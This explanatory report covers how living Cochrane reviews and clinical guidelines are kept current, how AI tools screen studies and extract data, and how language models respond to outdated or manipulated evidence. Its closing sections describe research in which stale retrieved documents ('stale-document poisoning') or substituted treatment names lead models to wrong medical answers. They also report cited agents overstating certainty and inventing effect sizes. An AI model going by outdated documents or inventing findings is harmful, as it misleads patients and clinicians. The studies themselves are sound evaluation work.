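Cochrane's 2019 procedure uses a "What's New" table at the review to show readers, between updates, whether anyone has checked it lately. The note in the table depends on the result of the monthly search. If the search found nothing, the editor enters the new search date. If it found studies that would not change the conclusions, the note gives the date and the number of studies waiting to be added. If an important change is coming, the note can list the new studies and the month in which to expect the update, and later searches add to it until the update appears. Leaving new evidence out for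 now requires a justification and an editor's approval.

Unlike an ordinary review, a living review separates the date of the last search that contributed to its text from the date of the last search that found no reason to change it. The e-cigarette team published its monthly notes with the review until March 2023 and has since kept them in a spreadsheet on its own website. An assistant with only the review in its corpus would find a search date of 1 March 2025, even if the team had screened the literature every month since.

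Every update of a Cochrane review is published separately with its own permanent identifier, so the same review can exist in many citable versions. Reporting the search results gets harder with each round, because the review team must combine the records found, excluded and included across all the monthly searches into one diagram. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews to living ones. Cochrane is also exploring whether living reviews could publish their data more often than their text.

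### Watching a whole guideline

A guideline can cover a hundred topics, too many for the e-cigarette team's routine. *Methods for living guidelines* (McDonald, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) draws on Australian, British and American experience to describe the choices a guideline group faces, including how often to search, which sources to use, how much to automate and how to check that the system works. Three programmes have made these choices very differently.

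| Programme | Interval | Sources | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian stroke guideline | Monthly | PubMed only, for reviews and randomised trials | About 400 records a month, of which about 67 go to panels |
| Australian COVID-19 guideline | Daily | PubMed, preprints, leading journals, trial websites, retraction notices | One specialist, 15 hours a week at the peak and 3 in 2023 |
| NICE priority areas | 1 to 3 months, or up to 12 if little turns up | Usually three databases, plus trial registries and reports from the health system | Varies with the area |

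The stroke team runs one search of PubMed, a free database of medical literature, for all its topics. According to *Evidence surveillance for a living clinical guideline* (2025), about a sixth of the records go on to the expert panels, which is far less reading than an exhaustive search would require. In the Spanish study of 113 recommendations, only one reference in 567 could trigger an update.

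A narrow search can miss relevant evidence, so the stroke team compared theirs with Epistemonikos, a database of systematic reviews, and with Cochrane's register of stroke trials. The team found the narrow search reliable, judging by the potential effect on recommendations. That is a sensible standard for a guideline, although the people who built the search also checked it. Accounts of the schedule differ, and *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* gives the interval as three months.

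Most of what the stroke search finds doesn't change the advice. Turner and colleagues examined 44 topics and found that 40 had gained new studies since 2017, but recommendations had changed for only eight and were under revision for six more. The number of new studies poorly predicted which recommendations would change. The team added 41 studies on spasticity (stiff, tight muscles after a stroke) without changing the advice, while five studies on a type of hole in the heart led to a change.

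The COVID-19 guideline needed a different design because its panels published new versions every week for much of the pandemic. McDonald and Turner (2024), in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, explain that a delay of even one day could push a study into the following week's cycle. Ordinary databases were too slow, so an information specialist checked preprints (papers posted before peer review) and a handful of leading journals each morning, and used PubMed alerts to catch most of the rest. Of the 129 studies in the guideline's first year, 61 had appeared as preprints and 50 in those journals, sometimes after a preprint. On 15 July 2020 a large British trial posted its results on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and the next day's version of the guideline highlighted them before the panel had formally revised its recommendation.

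The specialist also looked for studies that journals had retracted. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of hydroxychloroquine and retracted it within weeks over doubts about the data. The team set up alerts for retractions and expressions of concern, and removed several studies of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin that would have stayed in the guideline if the team had searched only for new trials.

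One person could manage this because the guideline covered treatment but not testing, vaccines or public health measures, so the evidence needed was usually randomised trials. For subjects such as pregnancy, the team relied on living reviews by other groups. The specialist also dropped two official subject headings for COVID-19 from the search because they kept returning papers on how the pandemic had disrupted other trials. McDonald and Turner doubt that any guideline needs daily searches outside a global emergency, and before 2020 they had found monthly searches more than adequate for stroke.

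NICE has more than 350 guidelines and cannot search continually for all of them. Under interim principles set out in its *Surveillance*, NICE groups related recommendations into "key priority areas" and chooses how to monitor each one. It can search for ongoing trials and assess them when their results are available, search for new publications, or collect information from the health system, such as drug safety alerts and questions from the public. NICE can combine these methods or switch between them.

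NICE sets its search interval by how many relevant studies its searches find. If they find many, it repeats them every one to three months. If they find few, it gradually extends the interval from three months to twelve, and it stops after a year of low yield. NICE also stops searching once it has enough evidence to trigger an update, whereas the e-cigarette team keeps searching while it writes. NICE does not actively search for evidence on recommendations outside its priority areas. It records whatever people submit about them, assesses safety issues as they arrive and keeps the rest for its next review of priorities.

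Many events besides new studies prompt NICE to check a guideline. NICE's *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate* lists changes in law or policy, the withdrawal of a drug from the market, and a new NICE guideline that contradicts an existing one. A system that monitored only medical journals would miss these events.

### Rules for revising

After finding a relevant study, a review group still has to decide whether to revise the review. Cochrane's handbook recommends a framework that Garner and colleagues produced in 2016 through an international consensus process. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) explains the framework's questions in order. Authors first ask whether the review's question still matters to decision-makers and whether the original review used sound methods. They then ask whether there are new studies, information or methods, and finally whether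 adding them would be likely to change the findings. If not, they can usually leave the review alone, though they may still update it to keep it credible.

This order saves work, because a group that searched first could spend weeks on a question that no longer interests anyone, or add trials to a review that should be redone from scratch.

A guideline panel has more to consider than a review team. NICE's *Surveillance decision framework and multi-criteria decision framework* covers safety, cost, health inequalities and whether doctors have trouble following the current advice. Staff also check whether large trials are likely to report within six months, in which case waiting may be better than revising twice. NICE can then update the guideline after a review of the evidence, leave it unchanged for now, withdraw some or all of it, or amend the text without reviewing the evidence.

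Other groups have tried to make the judgement about new evidence more mechanical. The signals that Shojania and colleagues defined in 2007 became known as the Ottawa method. The RAND method, from the American research organisation, relies more on people. Researchers run a limited search of leading journals and ask experts whether each conclusion still holds.

In the invented e-cigarette example, the Ottawa criteria would give a signal only because the p-value rises from 0.015 to 0.07, so the result is no longer statistically significant. The benefit shrinks from 34% to 20%, which is still 58% of its former size and above the cut-off of half. The e-cigarette team's own triggers are broader because they include changes in certainty and studies of new groups of people, neither of which would show up in a recalculated average.

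There is little evidence on how well signal methods work. Shekelle, Motala and Johnsen found good agreement between signals and later changes in conclusions, but they could not check reviews that had no later edition. Cumpston and Flemyng conclude that there is still no consensus on when to update and that review authors must ultimately use their own judgement. Cochrane's 2019 guidance notes that nobody has established numerical thresholds for how much a result must change.

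A group can update at fixed intervals instead of judging whether new evidence warrants an update. Cochrane allows this when authors expect a lot of new evidence, and the busiest of its pilot reviews published every four months. Co-authors and editors can easily plan around the schedule. However, some updates will change nothing that matters, and an important finding may wait for months, so Cochrane prefers triggers. A trigger works only if somebody extracts and assesses the new data each month, or can predict how a study would affect the review without doing so.

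### Why repeated analysis raises false alarms

Every time a group adds new trials to a meta-analysis and tests the result again, chance gets another opportunity to mislead it. By convention a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time, but that figure applies to a single analysis. Suppose a treatment does nothing and the evidence arrives in equal batches. After $k$ batches the test statistic is

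$$Z_k=\frac{z_1+z_2+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where each $z_i$ is the result of one batch, scattered around zero by chance. The result looks significant if $Z_k$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The probability that this happens at least once is 5% with one analysis, 8.3% with two, 14.2% with five and 19.3% with ten. Ten separate experiments would give 40%. The risk in a growing meta-analysis is lower because each analysis contains all the earlier data.

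Searches that find no new studies don't raise the risk of a false positive, because the estimate doesn't change. The e-cigarette team's 30 searches therefore don't count as 30 tests. But re-analyses do count, even if the team doesn't publish them. A team that publishes whenever a result becomes significant will tend to publish when chance has pushed the estimate upwards.

Statisticians have adapted a correction from clinical trials, in which monitors also look at results before the end. They decide how much evidence they would need to detect an effect of a given size, and demand a stricter threshold while they have only part of it. With a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the evidence needed is

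$$I=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln RR)^2}$$

in the same units as the weights above. At a first analysis, one common version of the correction sets the threshold at $1.96/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the share of $I$ that is already available.

In the comparison of e-cigarettes with and without nicotine, the evidence has a weight of 69 and the test statistic is 2.43. If the analyst plans to detect a risk ratio of 1.34, the required weight is about 92. Three-quarters of that is already available, so the threshold is 2.26 and the result passes. If the analyst plans to detect a ratio of 1.20, the required weight rises to about 236 and the threshold to 3.6, so the same result falls short. This calculation leaves out earlier analyses and differences between trials, both of which would complicate it.

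One reason to be wary of such corrections is that they depend on a choice by the analyst. Another is that trial monitors can stop recruitment when a result crosses the threshold, while review authors can't control which trials other people run next. Readers who have to act now also need the current estimate with its confidence interval and certainty rating, whether or not it has passed a test. The Cochrane chapter by Cumpston and Flemyng discourages sequential methods in updated meta-analyses. False alarms still occur, however, and without a correction, reviewers have to guard against them when they rate certainty. A barely significant result from a few small trials should be rated down for imprecision.

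Cochrane makes an exception for a series of trials that researchers have planned together in advance. Chapter 22 of its handbook, which Cochrane revised in November 2026, covers these series. The new version includes ALL-IN meta-analysis, whose error rate holds however often researchers analyse the data. Planning before any results are known also leaves less room to choose methods that favour a particular answer.

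### When to stop

The conditions for starting a living review also determine when to stop, and Cochrane advises teams to check every year whether their review still meets them. Authors should state the stopping conditions in the protocol, before anyone becomes attached to the project. The practical guide *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* gives the same advice and warns that the number of records to screen grows with successive updates.

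The e-cigarette team would consider stopping if it had high certainty for every outcome and comparison. It has high certainty about how e-cigarettes compare with nicotine replacement for quitting, but the evidence on serious harms is still of low or very low certainty. After 18 months, the team reassessed the review's living status with a public survey and a focus group, and continued mainly because of the doubts about safety. Butler and colleagues cite a review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, whose team searched monthly from May 2017 and left living mode in August 2022 because the evidence was certain enough. A review of convalescent plasma for COVID-19 slowed down without stopping, moving from weekly to monthly searches in 2021.

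A lack of funding can end a living review while relevant evidence is still being published. Government funding for the Australian COVID-19 guideline ran out at the end of 2022, and the team shrank by two-thirds. The team searched daily until May 2023, then weekly until September, a month after the guideline was retired with more than 200 recommendations.

Cochrane asks authors who take a review out of living mode to do one last update, remove the description of monthly searches from the methods, and state in the abstract when the review was living and why that ended. Without these changes, the review would still describe monthly searches that had stopped.

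## Do living reviews stay current in practice?

Many living reviews end without a retirement notice. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 living reviews published by April 2021, nearly two-thirds of them on COVID-19. None had a retirement notice in its latest version. The median review had two versions, the original and one update, while the most active had 19.

Teams that kept updating were fairly punctual. The typical interval between versions was 12% longer than planned, so a review due every six months came out roughly every seven. But of the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, eight (42%) had gone more than three times that interval since their latest version. With so few reviews, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost two-thirds. The 42% may also be too low, because it leaves out reviews that were never updated.

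### Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined all 25 living reviews on COVID-19 in Cochrane's library in June 2023. Thirteen (52%) had never been updated, eight had been updated once and four more than once. Twenty were still labelled living, but seven of those had gone more than a year without a new version. Of the six teams that had committed to an update every four to six months, one kept to it. Cochrane's update rate was still higher than the rates in earlier analyses that De Silva and colleagues cite, which found updates for about a quarter of 64 living reviews on COVID-19 and for 38% of 213 living reviews on all topics.

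To find trials the reviews were missing, the team then compared 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still in living mode with the Australian COVID-19 guideline, which used daily searches and had a nearly complete list of randomised trials. Of the 241 trials that fitted the reviews' criteria, the reviews had dealt with 118, listed four as awaiting assessment and were missing the other 119. Of the missing trials, 69, with over 22,000 participants, had appeared after the latest version of the review, and 49, with over 14,000 participants, had appeared while the manuscript was with Cochrane's editors.

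A review can lack half the trials and still reach the right conclusion. Most of the review authors interviewed for the study believed their reviews had done so, but nobody re-ran the analyses to check. Six of the 12 updated reviews reported changed conclusions, two reported unchanged ones and four gave no information. That share of changed conclusions is much higher than the 4% among ordinary Cochrane reviews from 2010. However, the pandemic reviews started with almost no evidence, and some teams updated only when a conclusion was about to change, which raises the share.

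*Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* also uses the 2010 reviews to test whether authors update sooner when a new trial appears. It compares 15 reviews that had a relevant new trial within a year of publication with 156 that had none. The median time to the next search was 25.3 months in the first group and 34.4 in the second (p = 0.05). With only 15 reviews in one group, the study can't settle whether new trials speed up updates, but two years is a long time to go without a new search when a relevant trial appeared in the first year.

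The eight reviews whose conclusions changed had waited longer, a median of 48.4 months against 32.7 for those whose conclusions stayed the same. Authors may have neglected the reviews that most needed attention, or the longer wait may have given more trials time to appear and change the result.

Some reviews probably should not have been run as living reviews. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, July 2026) compared 23 Cochrane living reviews with 23 drawn at random from 113 by other publishers. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three of Cochrane's conditions for living mode, and six followed all of its guidance on methods. None of the reviews from other publishers clearly met all three conditions or followed all the guidance. In a smaller search, which found ten reviews from 2025 and early 2026, four of the five Cochrane reviews met the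 conditions, as did one of the other five. The team gave credit only for what was explicitly reported, so some reviews may have met standards without reporting it. According to PubMed, only ten of the 46 reviews in the main comparison had been cited in a clinical guideline, which suggests that few decisions depended on the rest.

### The Australian stroke guideline

The best-documented success is Australia's living stroke guideline. In October 2020, two years into its pilot, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues surveyed the people who produce it and the clinicians who use it (*Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, 2024). They also interviewed 29 people and analysed five years of web traffic.

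Of the roughly 115 users who answered each survey question, 69% trusted the living version more than the old static guideline, 66% were more likely to follow it and 58% intended to use it more often. But only 178 of the 18,240 people who were sent the survey answered any of it, so the respondents were probably the guideline's keenest readers.

The number of people visiting the guideline online rose from 16,517 in 2016 to 53,154 in 2020. Living methods don't explain all of that growth, because page views quadrupled in the three months after a new edition came out in September 2017, before the living pilot began. Wiles and colleagues also had no figures from earlier static editions for comparison.

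Among the producers, 43 of 46 thought the process worked well, but 23 of 41 said it had increased their workload, most often because updates came more regularly. Four reported less work because each update was smaller. People complained more about the unpredictable timing of the work than about the amount. Many contributors were volunteers, and both they and the project team worried about funding. The evaluation gives no cost figure and recommends that future studies measure costs. It also didn't test whether the recommendations were up to date or whether patients did better.

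The stroke guideline has two advantages over a typical living review. A central team at the Stroke Foundation coordinates the volunteers, and many of those interviewed credited the team with the project's success. The foundation also publishes revised recommendations directly on an online platform, without going through a journal, after a writing group agrees on them and a steering group approves them.

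### What slows living reviews down

The journal stage became the slowest for Cochrane's teams. Of 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 appeared within three months. None of the 13 submitted later did, and ten took more than six months. De Silva and colleagues attribute much of the delay to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial work. One author recalled a peer review that lasted half a year. Another described finishing a review quickly but already working on the next update when it came out. Across all 44 versions, the median time from search to publication was 152 days.

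Six authors, who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews, described other obstacles in interviews. Clinicians who had made time for reviews in 2020 went back to their normal jobs. When grants ended, some institutions paid for the work themselves, as one task among many, while other teams retired their reviews. Search results also kept growing, particularly for diagnostic tests, where poor studies multiplied faster than good ones. One team gave up because new studies no longer improved what it could tell people. Experience helped, and one author wanted the same editors on every update so that the editors wouldn't have to relearn the topic.

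### How well AI screens studies and extracts data

Several of these authors hoped software would take over the repetitive work. Screening is the most developed application. Its main measure is sensitivity, the share of eligible studies that the software keeps, because a wrongly rejected study disappears from the review, while a wrongly kept one takes somebody a few minutes to exclude.

The strongest published results come from otto-SR, a system built on language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that, in a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible records, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible records. On 4,495 data items from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%.

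Other tests had weaker results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three models on five reviews. Two kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, and the third kept between 77% and 89%. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (2026) reports sensitivity between 82% and 93% on two questions about liver disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) reports sensitivities of 67.5% and 80% for two models that ran on the reviewers' own computers, too low for either to exclude studies alone. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the results vary enough that a review team can't assume one tool's score applies to another tool or topic.

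One way to limit the risk is to let several agents vote and pass their disagreements to people. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) applied this to a published analysis of first treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The agents agreed on 1,684 of 1,784 trial records, leaving 100 for a person to read. Of the 14 trials they agreed to include, 12 were in the published analysis.

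The most realistic test of AI-assisted data extraction took place within six ongoing reviews. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had versions of Claude extract data from 63 studies and a person check the output, while other reviewers extracted the same data without AI. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each item found errors in 9.0% of the AI-assisted items and 11.0% of the human-only items. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

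That would save about ten hours on the latest version of the e-cigarette review, which added 14 studies. The new version came out more than eight months after its last search. Faster screening would save more time, especially for reviews with thousands of records, but neither would shorten the wait for peer reviewers. AI could help indirectly if cheaper updates let a team keep working after its grant ran out.

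### Updating a whole review

The otto-SR team also reproduced and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had included 64, and it wrongly excluded none in the median review. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the verified data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. According to UBC Wiki, the 12 updates took two days, which may not include the human checking.

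Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, went further and put the whole cycle on a schedule. They study how well people perform when they work with AI, rather than medicine, but they follow the steps of a living review. At the start of each cycle, an agent collects the papers that cite, or are cited by, the studies already included. Other agents screen the abstracts, read the full texts, extract the results and recalculate the averages. By 26 October 2026, the system had processed 15,495 records and included 420 papers.

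The checks on this work were small. An auditing agent from a different model family re-examined 30 papers at each step and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but a sample that small can't rule out errors in up to about one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples of 30 themselves. They describe this as a sanity check and warn that models from different families can make the same mistakes.

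Writing the conclusion is harder to automate. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews using the open web, with the reviews themselves blocked. They split each answer into single facts and graded it with an F1 score, which combines the share of those facts that the review supports with the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covers. The best of the eight original systems scored 0.337 out of 1, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. Cochrane's own conclusions scored 0.95 under the same grading.

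These scores probably understate how well the agents would update a review. The grading marks down true statements that the review does not contain, and two doctors who graded a sample agreed only 69% of the time on whether a statement was supported. The agents also started from nothing, whereas a team updating a review has a protocol and an earlier version.

More worryingly, between 45% and 84% of the answers, depending on the system, contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the agents' work and found failures of synthesis in 18, such as overstating "very uncertain" evidence or inventing an effect size. Only six had problems with finding or choosing sources. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* similarly found that, on liver disease, the models screened well but wrote poor manuscripts. Certainty ratings are the part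 of a review most likely to change, so an agent that exaggerates certainty is weak at the task living reviews most often need.

*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that runs a meta-analysis from search to report but leaves the question, the inclusion criteria, the choice of subgroups and the interpretation to researchers. A guideline panel must also weigh benefits against costs and harms, which none of these tests covered.

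### CESAR and RAISE

A shortage of trustworthy evaluations has limited the use of automation tools for reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a survey of 253 reviewers and guideline developers, 89% of whom had used some automation. Many had abandoned a tool, and the biggest barrier was knowing too little about how well the tools worked.

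*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for CESAR, a Cochrane study of AI tools for updating reviews. CESAR uses the design of the platform trials that tested COVID-19 drugs, in which several treatments share one control group and researchers can add or drop treatments along the way. It compares AI tools with the usual pair of human reviewers. The tools handle abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews, some alone and some with human help. The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

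According to slides by Gartlehner, a screening tool is dropped from *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR) if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that finds 18 of 20 eligible studies therefore stays in, because its interval extends past 95%, while one that finds 180 of 200 is dropped, because its narrower interval ends below 95%. For extraction, the minimum sensitivity is 90%. In the 2025 study of extraction, the AI-assisted method reached 89.4% and the human reviewers 86.5%, so neither would have passed if CESAR measures sensitivity the same way.

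CESAR also tracks how each error affects the pooled results and the certainty ratings, which Cochrane describes as a first. Sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish missing two small studies that change nothing from missing one large study that reverses a conclusion. The sample of reviews is small and not random, and the analysis is only descriptive. The slides disclose that RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. University for Continuing Education Krems lists 30 November 2026 as the project's end date, and the team planned to write up the results afterwards.

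Reviewers have guidance called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). According to the summary in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), Cochrane, Campbell and two other networks that produce reviews ask authors who use AI to remain responsible for the result, report what the AI did and show that it has not made the review less rigorous. That paper, a survey of a machine-learning technique, is an example of such reporting, as it lists each step that AI agents carried out, how the authors checked it and what they found.

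RAISE also gives developers a framework for handing a tool over to reviewers. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* introduced it at an October 2026 training session. Cochrane gave compliance with RAISE double weight when it chose the tools for CESAR. The guidance makes somebody answerable for each AI step, but reviewers still have not agreed on a minimum acceptable accuracy. CESAR took its thresholds from a survey of what reviewers expect.

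### How to recognise a dormant review

De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews. Readers of Cochrane's library have few ways to spot one. In 2016 Cochrane proposed the labels "up to date", "update pending" and "no update planned" but never introduced them, and one author complained that she had no way to show that her team's review needed no further updates. *Annals of Internal Medicine* handled this better during the pandemic by publishing a short alert when new evidence left a conclusion unchanged and a full update when the evidence changed it.

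A retrieval-grounded assistant is more likely than a reader to mistake an outdated living review for a current one. If it retrieves a passage that describes monthly searches, it is likely to present the findings as current, even if the searches stopped two years earlier. The operator needs to store the date of the last search with each review and compare it with the promised search interval. A review with a six-month schedule that was last searched 20 months ago is probably dormant.

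A review with an old search date may still be maintained, since its team may log later searches elsewhere, as the e-cigarette team does. Only one of the 20 COVID-19 reviews in living mode, on the antiviral drug combination nirmatrelvir and ritonavir, had a public log like this. The assistant can still use a review without such a log if it tells the user the search date.

Automated updating will make recent search dates more common but less informative, because a system such as AutoAnalysis can renew its date every cycle without anyone reading the new studies. A search date from last week is therefore reassuring only if the record also shows who checked the results.

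## What happens when an assistant retrieves outdated evidence?

A replaced guideline or a dormant review does no harm until a model uses it. Outdated advice can reach the user in three ways. The model may answer from memory that predates the change. It may retrieve and follow an old document when it would have answered correctly without one. Or it may retrieve the current document among so many others that its answer misses the current advice. Retrieval is meant to fix the first problem, but it can cause the other two.

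### Old memory

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 into 16,501 questions, each with the verdict "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and for 512 of those the verdict had changed. In 2011, for example, Cochrane called for better trials on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2019, it concluded that the antibiotics may help a little. Eight models, the newest from January 2025, answered the 512 questions from memory, and 32% to 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict.

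That range is weaker evidence of old memory than it seems. A model guessing among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so only the highest figures (39% to 41%, for Mistral 24B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) are clearly above chance. The training data are stronger evidence. Vladika and colleagues counted how often the titles of the reviews occur in the training text of OLMo 2, which is public. Older reviews occur more often, since the web has had longer to cite them. Adding the abstract of the top PubMed result raised the F1 scores of five models by 3 to 16 points, but only to between 35 and 42 out of 100.

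In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar tilt towards older guidelines. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each built on a difference between two editions of a guideline. One option matches the current edition, one matches the old edition, two match neither, and one is "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the old advice 15% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 55% and 25%.

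Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, starting well before the models' training data ended, so a published cut-off date is a poor guide to which recommendations a model knows. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier edition had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current advice, so a lawyer who needs the guidance that applied in 2024 can't rely on a model's memory.

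Models also often fail to identify retracted research. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models without web access about 161 highly publicised articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, months before the models' training data ended. The models classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they did report a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason. They wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of roughly 49,000 answers about sound articles.

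The models often justified a "no" by pointing out that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests they had checked only the text they were given. An assistant that can search the web could look up the retraction notice, but one limited to a closed corpus can't, so it is unlikely to catch a retracted trial that stays in the corpus. The Australian COVID-19 team set up alerts for retractions, which models can't reliably identify from memory.

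### When an old document overturns a correct answer

The most direct test of old documents is *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026). It uses 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which one answer was correct until an official source replaced it with another. 87 are from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the rules of online platforms. For example, guidelines used to recommend routine beta-blockers after a heart attack that leaves the heart pumping normally, and have since pulled back. Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the old answer and two short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer.

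Stale-document poisoning is the team's name for what happens when an outdated document makes a model wrong on a question it answers correctly without the document. To measure it, they ask model $m$ every question with no document and keep the set $E_m$ that it gets right. Then they add the outdated document and ask again. The poisoning rate is the share of those answers that turn wrong:

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_{m,i}\neq y_i^*\right]$$

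Here $\hat y_{m,i}$ is the model's answer with the outdated document and $y_i^*$ is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The rate includes only questions in $E_m$, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. An answer too vague for the automatic judge to classify counts as wrong.

The team varied how the prompt introduced the document. A neutral prompt presented it as retrieved documentation from a given year, with no instruction attached. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers this way, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. Telling the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Real assistants often have a stricter instruction. The one that Lewis and colleagues built over NICE's guidelines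 tells the model to use only what the passages contain.

Labels also matter, at least for some models. When the team described the old document as the "most current" documentation, without telling the model to follow it, Qwen's rate rose from 37% to 61%. Llama's rose from 30% to 34%, which could be chance. A prompt template that calls every retrieved passage current may therefore make old ones more persuasive.

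The comparison across fields used both the label and the instruction. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, probably had the same prompt.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

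Medicine had the highest rate for every model, and the larger versions of Llama and Qwen did no better there than the small ones. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own, but it no longer answered 74 of those 83 correctly when given a single outdated document for each. Its figures for the other fields are less reliable because they come from 46 questions on law, 18 on software and 15 on platform rules.

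By contrast, when the team repeated the 87 medical questions on six open-weight models with the current document and the instruction to follow it, no correct answer turned wrong. The document also corrected 97% to 100% of each model's wrong answers. So the models use current documents well, but they use outdated ones almost as readily.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many outdated documents an assistant can tolerate. Consider only questions on which the advice has reversed, and let $s$ be the share for which the search returns the old document. Retrieval gives more correct answers than memory as long as $s$ stays below

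$$s^*=\frac{a_{\text{new}}-a_0}{a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}}}$$

where $a_0$ is the number of correct answers without documents, and $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers with current and outdated ones. Qwen2.5-72B got 55 of the 87 medical questions right alone, all 87 with the current document, and eight of its 55 survived the outdated one. Its limit is 32/79, or 41%. GPT-5.5 got 83 right alone and kept nine. If it would also answer all 87 correctly with current documents, its limit is 4/78, or 5%. The better a model's memory, the less it gains from retrieval and the cleaner its corpus has to be. The estimate ignores the value of citations and assumes that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer.

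### Why models don't resist

A model can recognise that a recommendation is outdated and still answer incorrectly when given it as evidence. In a prompt separate from the question-answering task, Ahmed and colleagues gave two small models the date of each medical recommendation and the date of the question, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When answering questions with the same outdated claims in the prompt, it still got 35 of 53 wrong. Qwen2.5-7B called most of the outdated recommendations uncertain, and got 36 of 49 wrong after doing so.

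Absurd content in a document also does little to stop models from relying on it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, along with reports of the underlying trials, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the resulting 809 cases.

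Without the trial reports, the models often replied that the effect was uncertain. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even when a poison had replaced the drug. Even when prompted to be sceptical, every model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for false treatments than for real ones. One model replied that the SIM card named as a treatment might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

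In fairness to the models, the questions asked what the supplied studies showed, and a model can report that without endorsing it. But a guideline that has since been replaced is far more believable than a trial of mustard gas. If models accept the trial, we shouldn't expect them to reject the guideline because of what it recommends.

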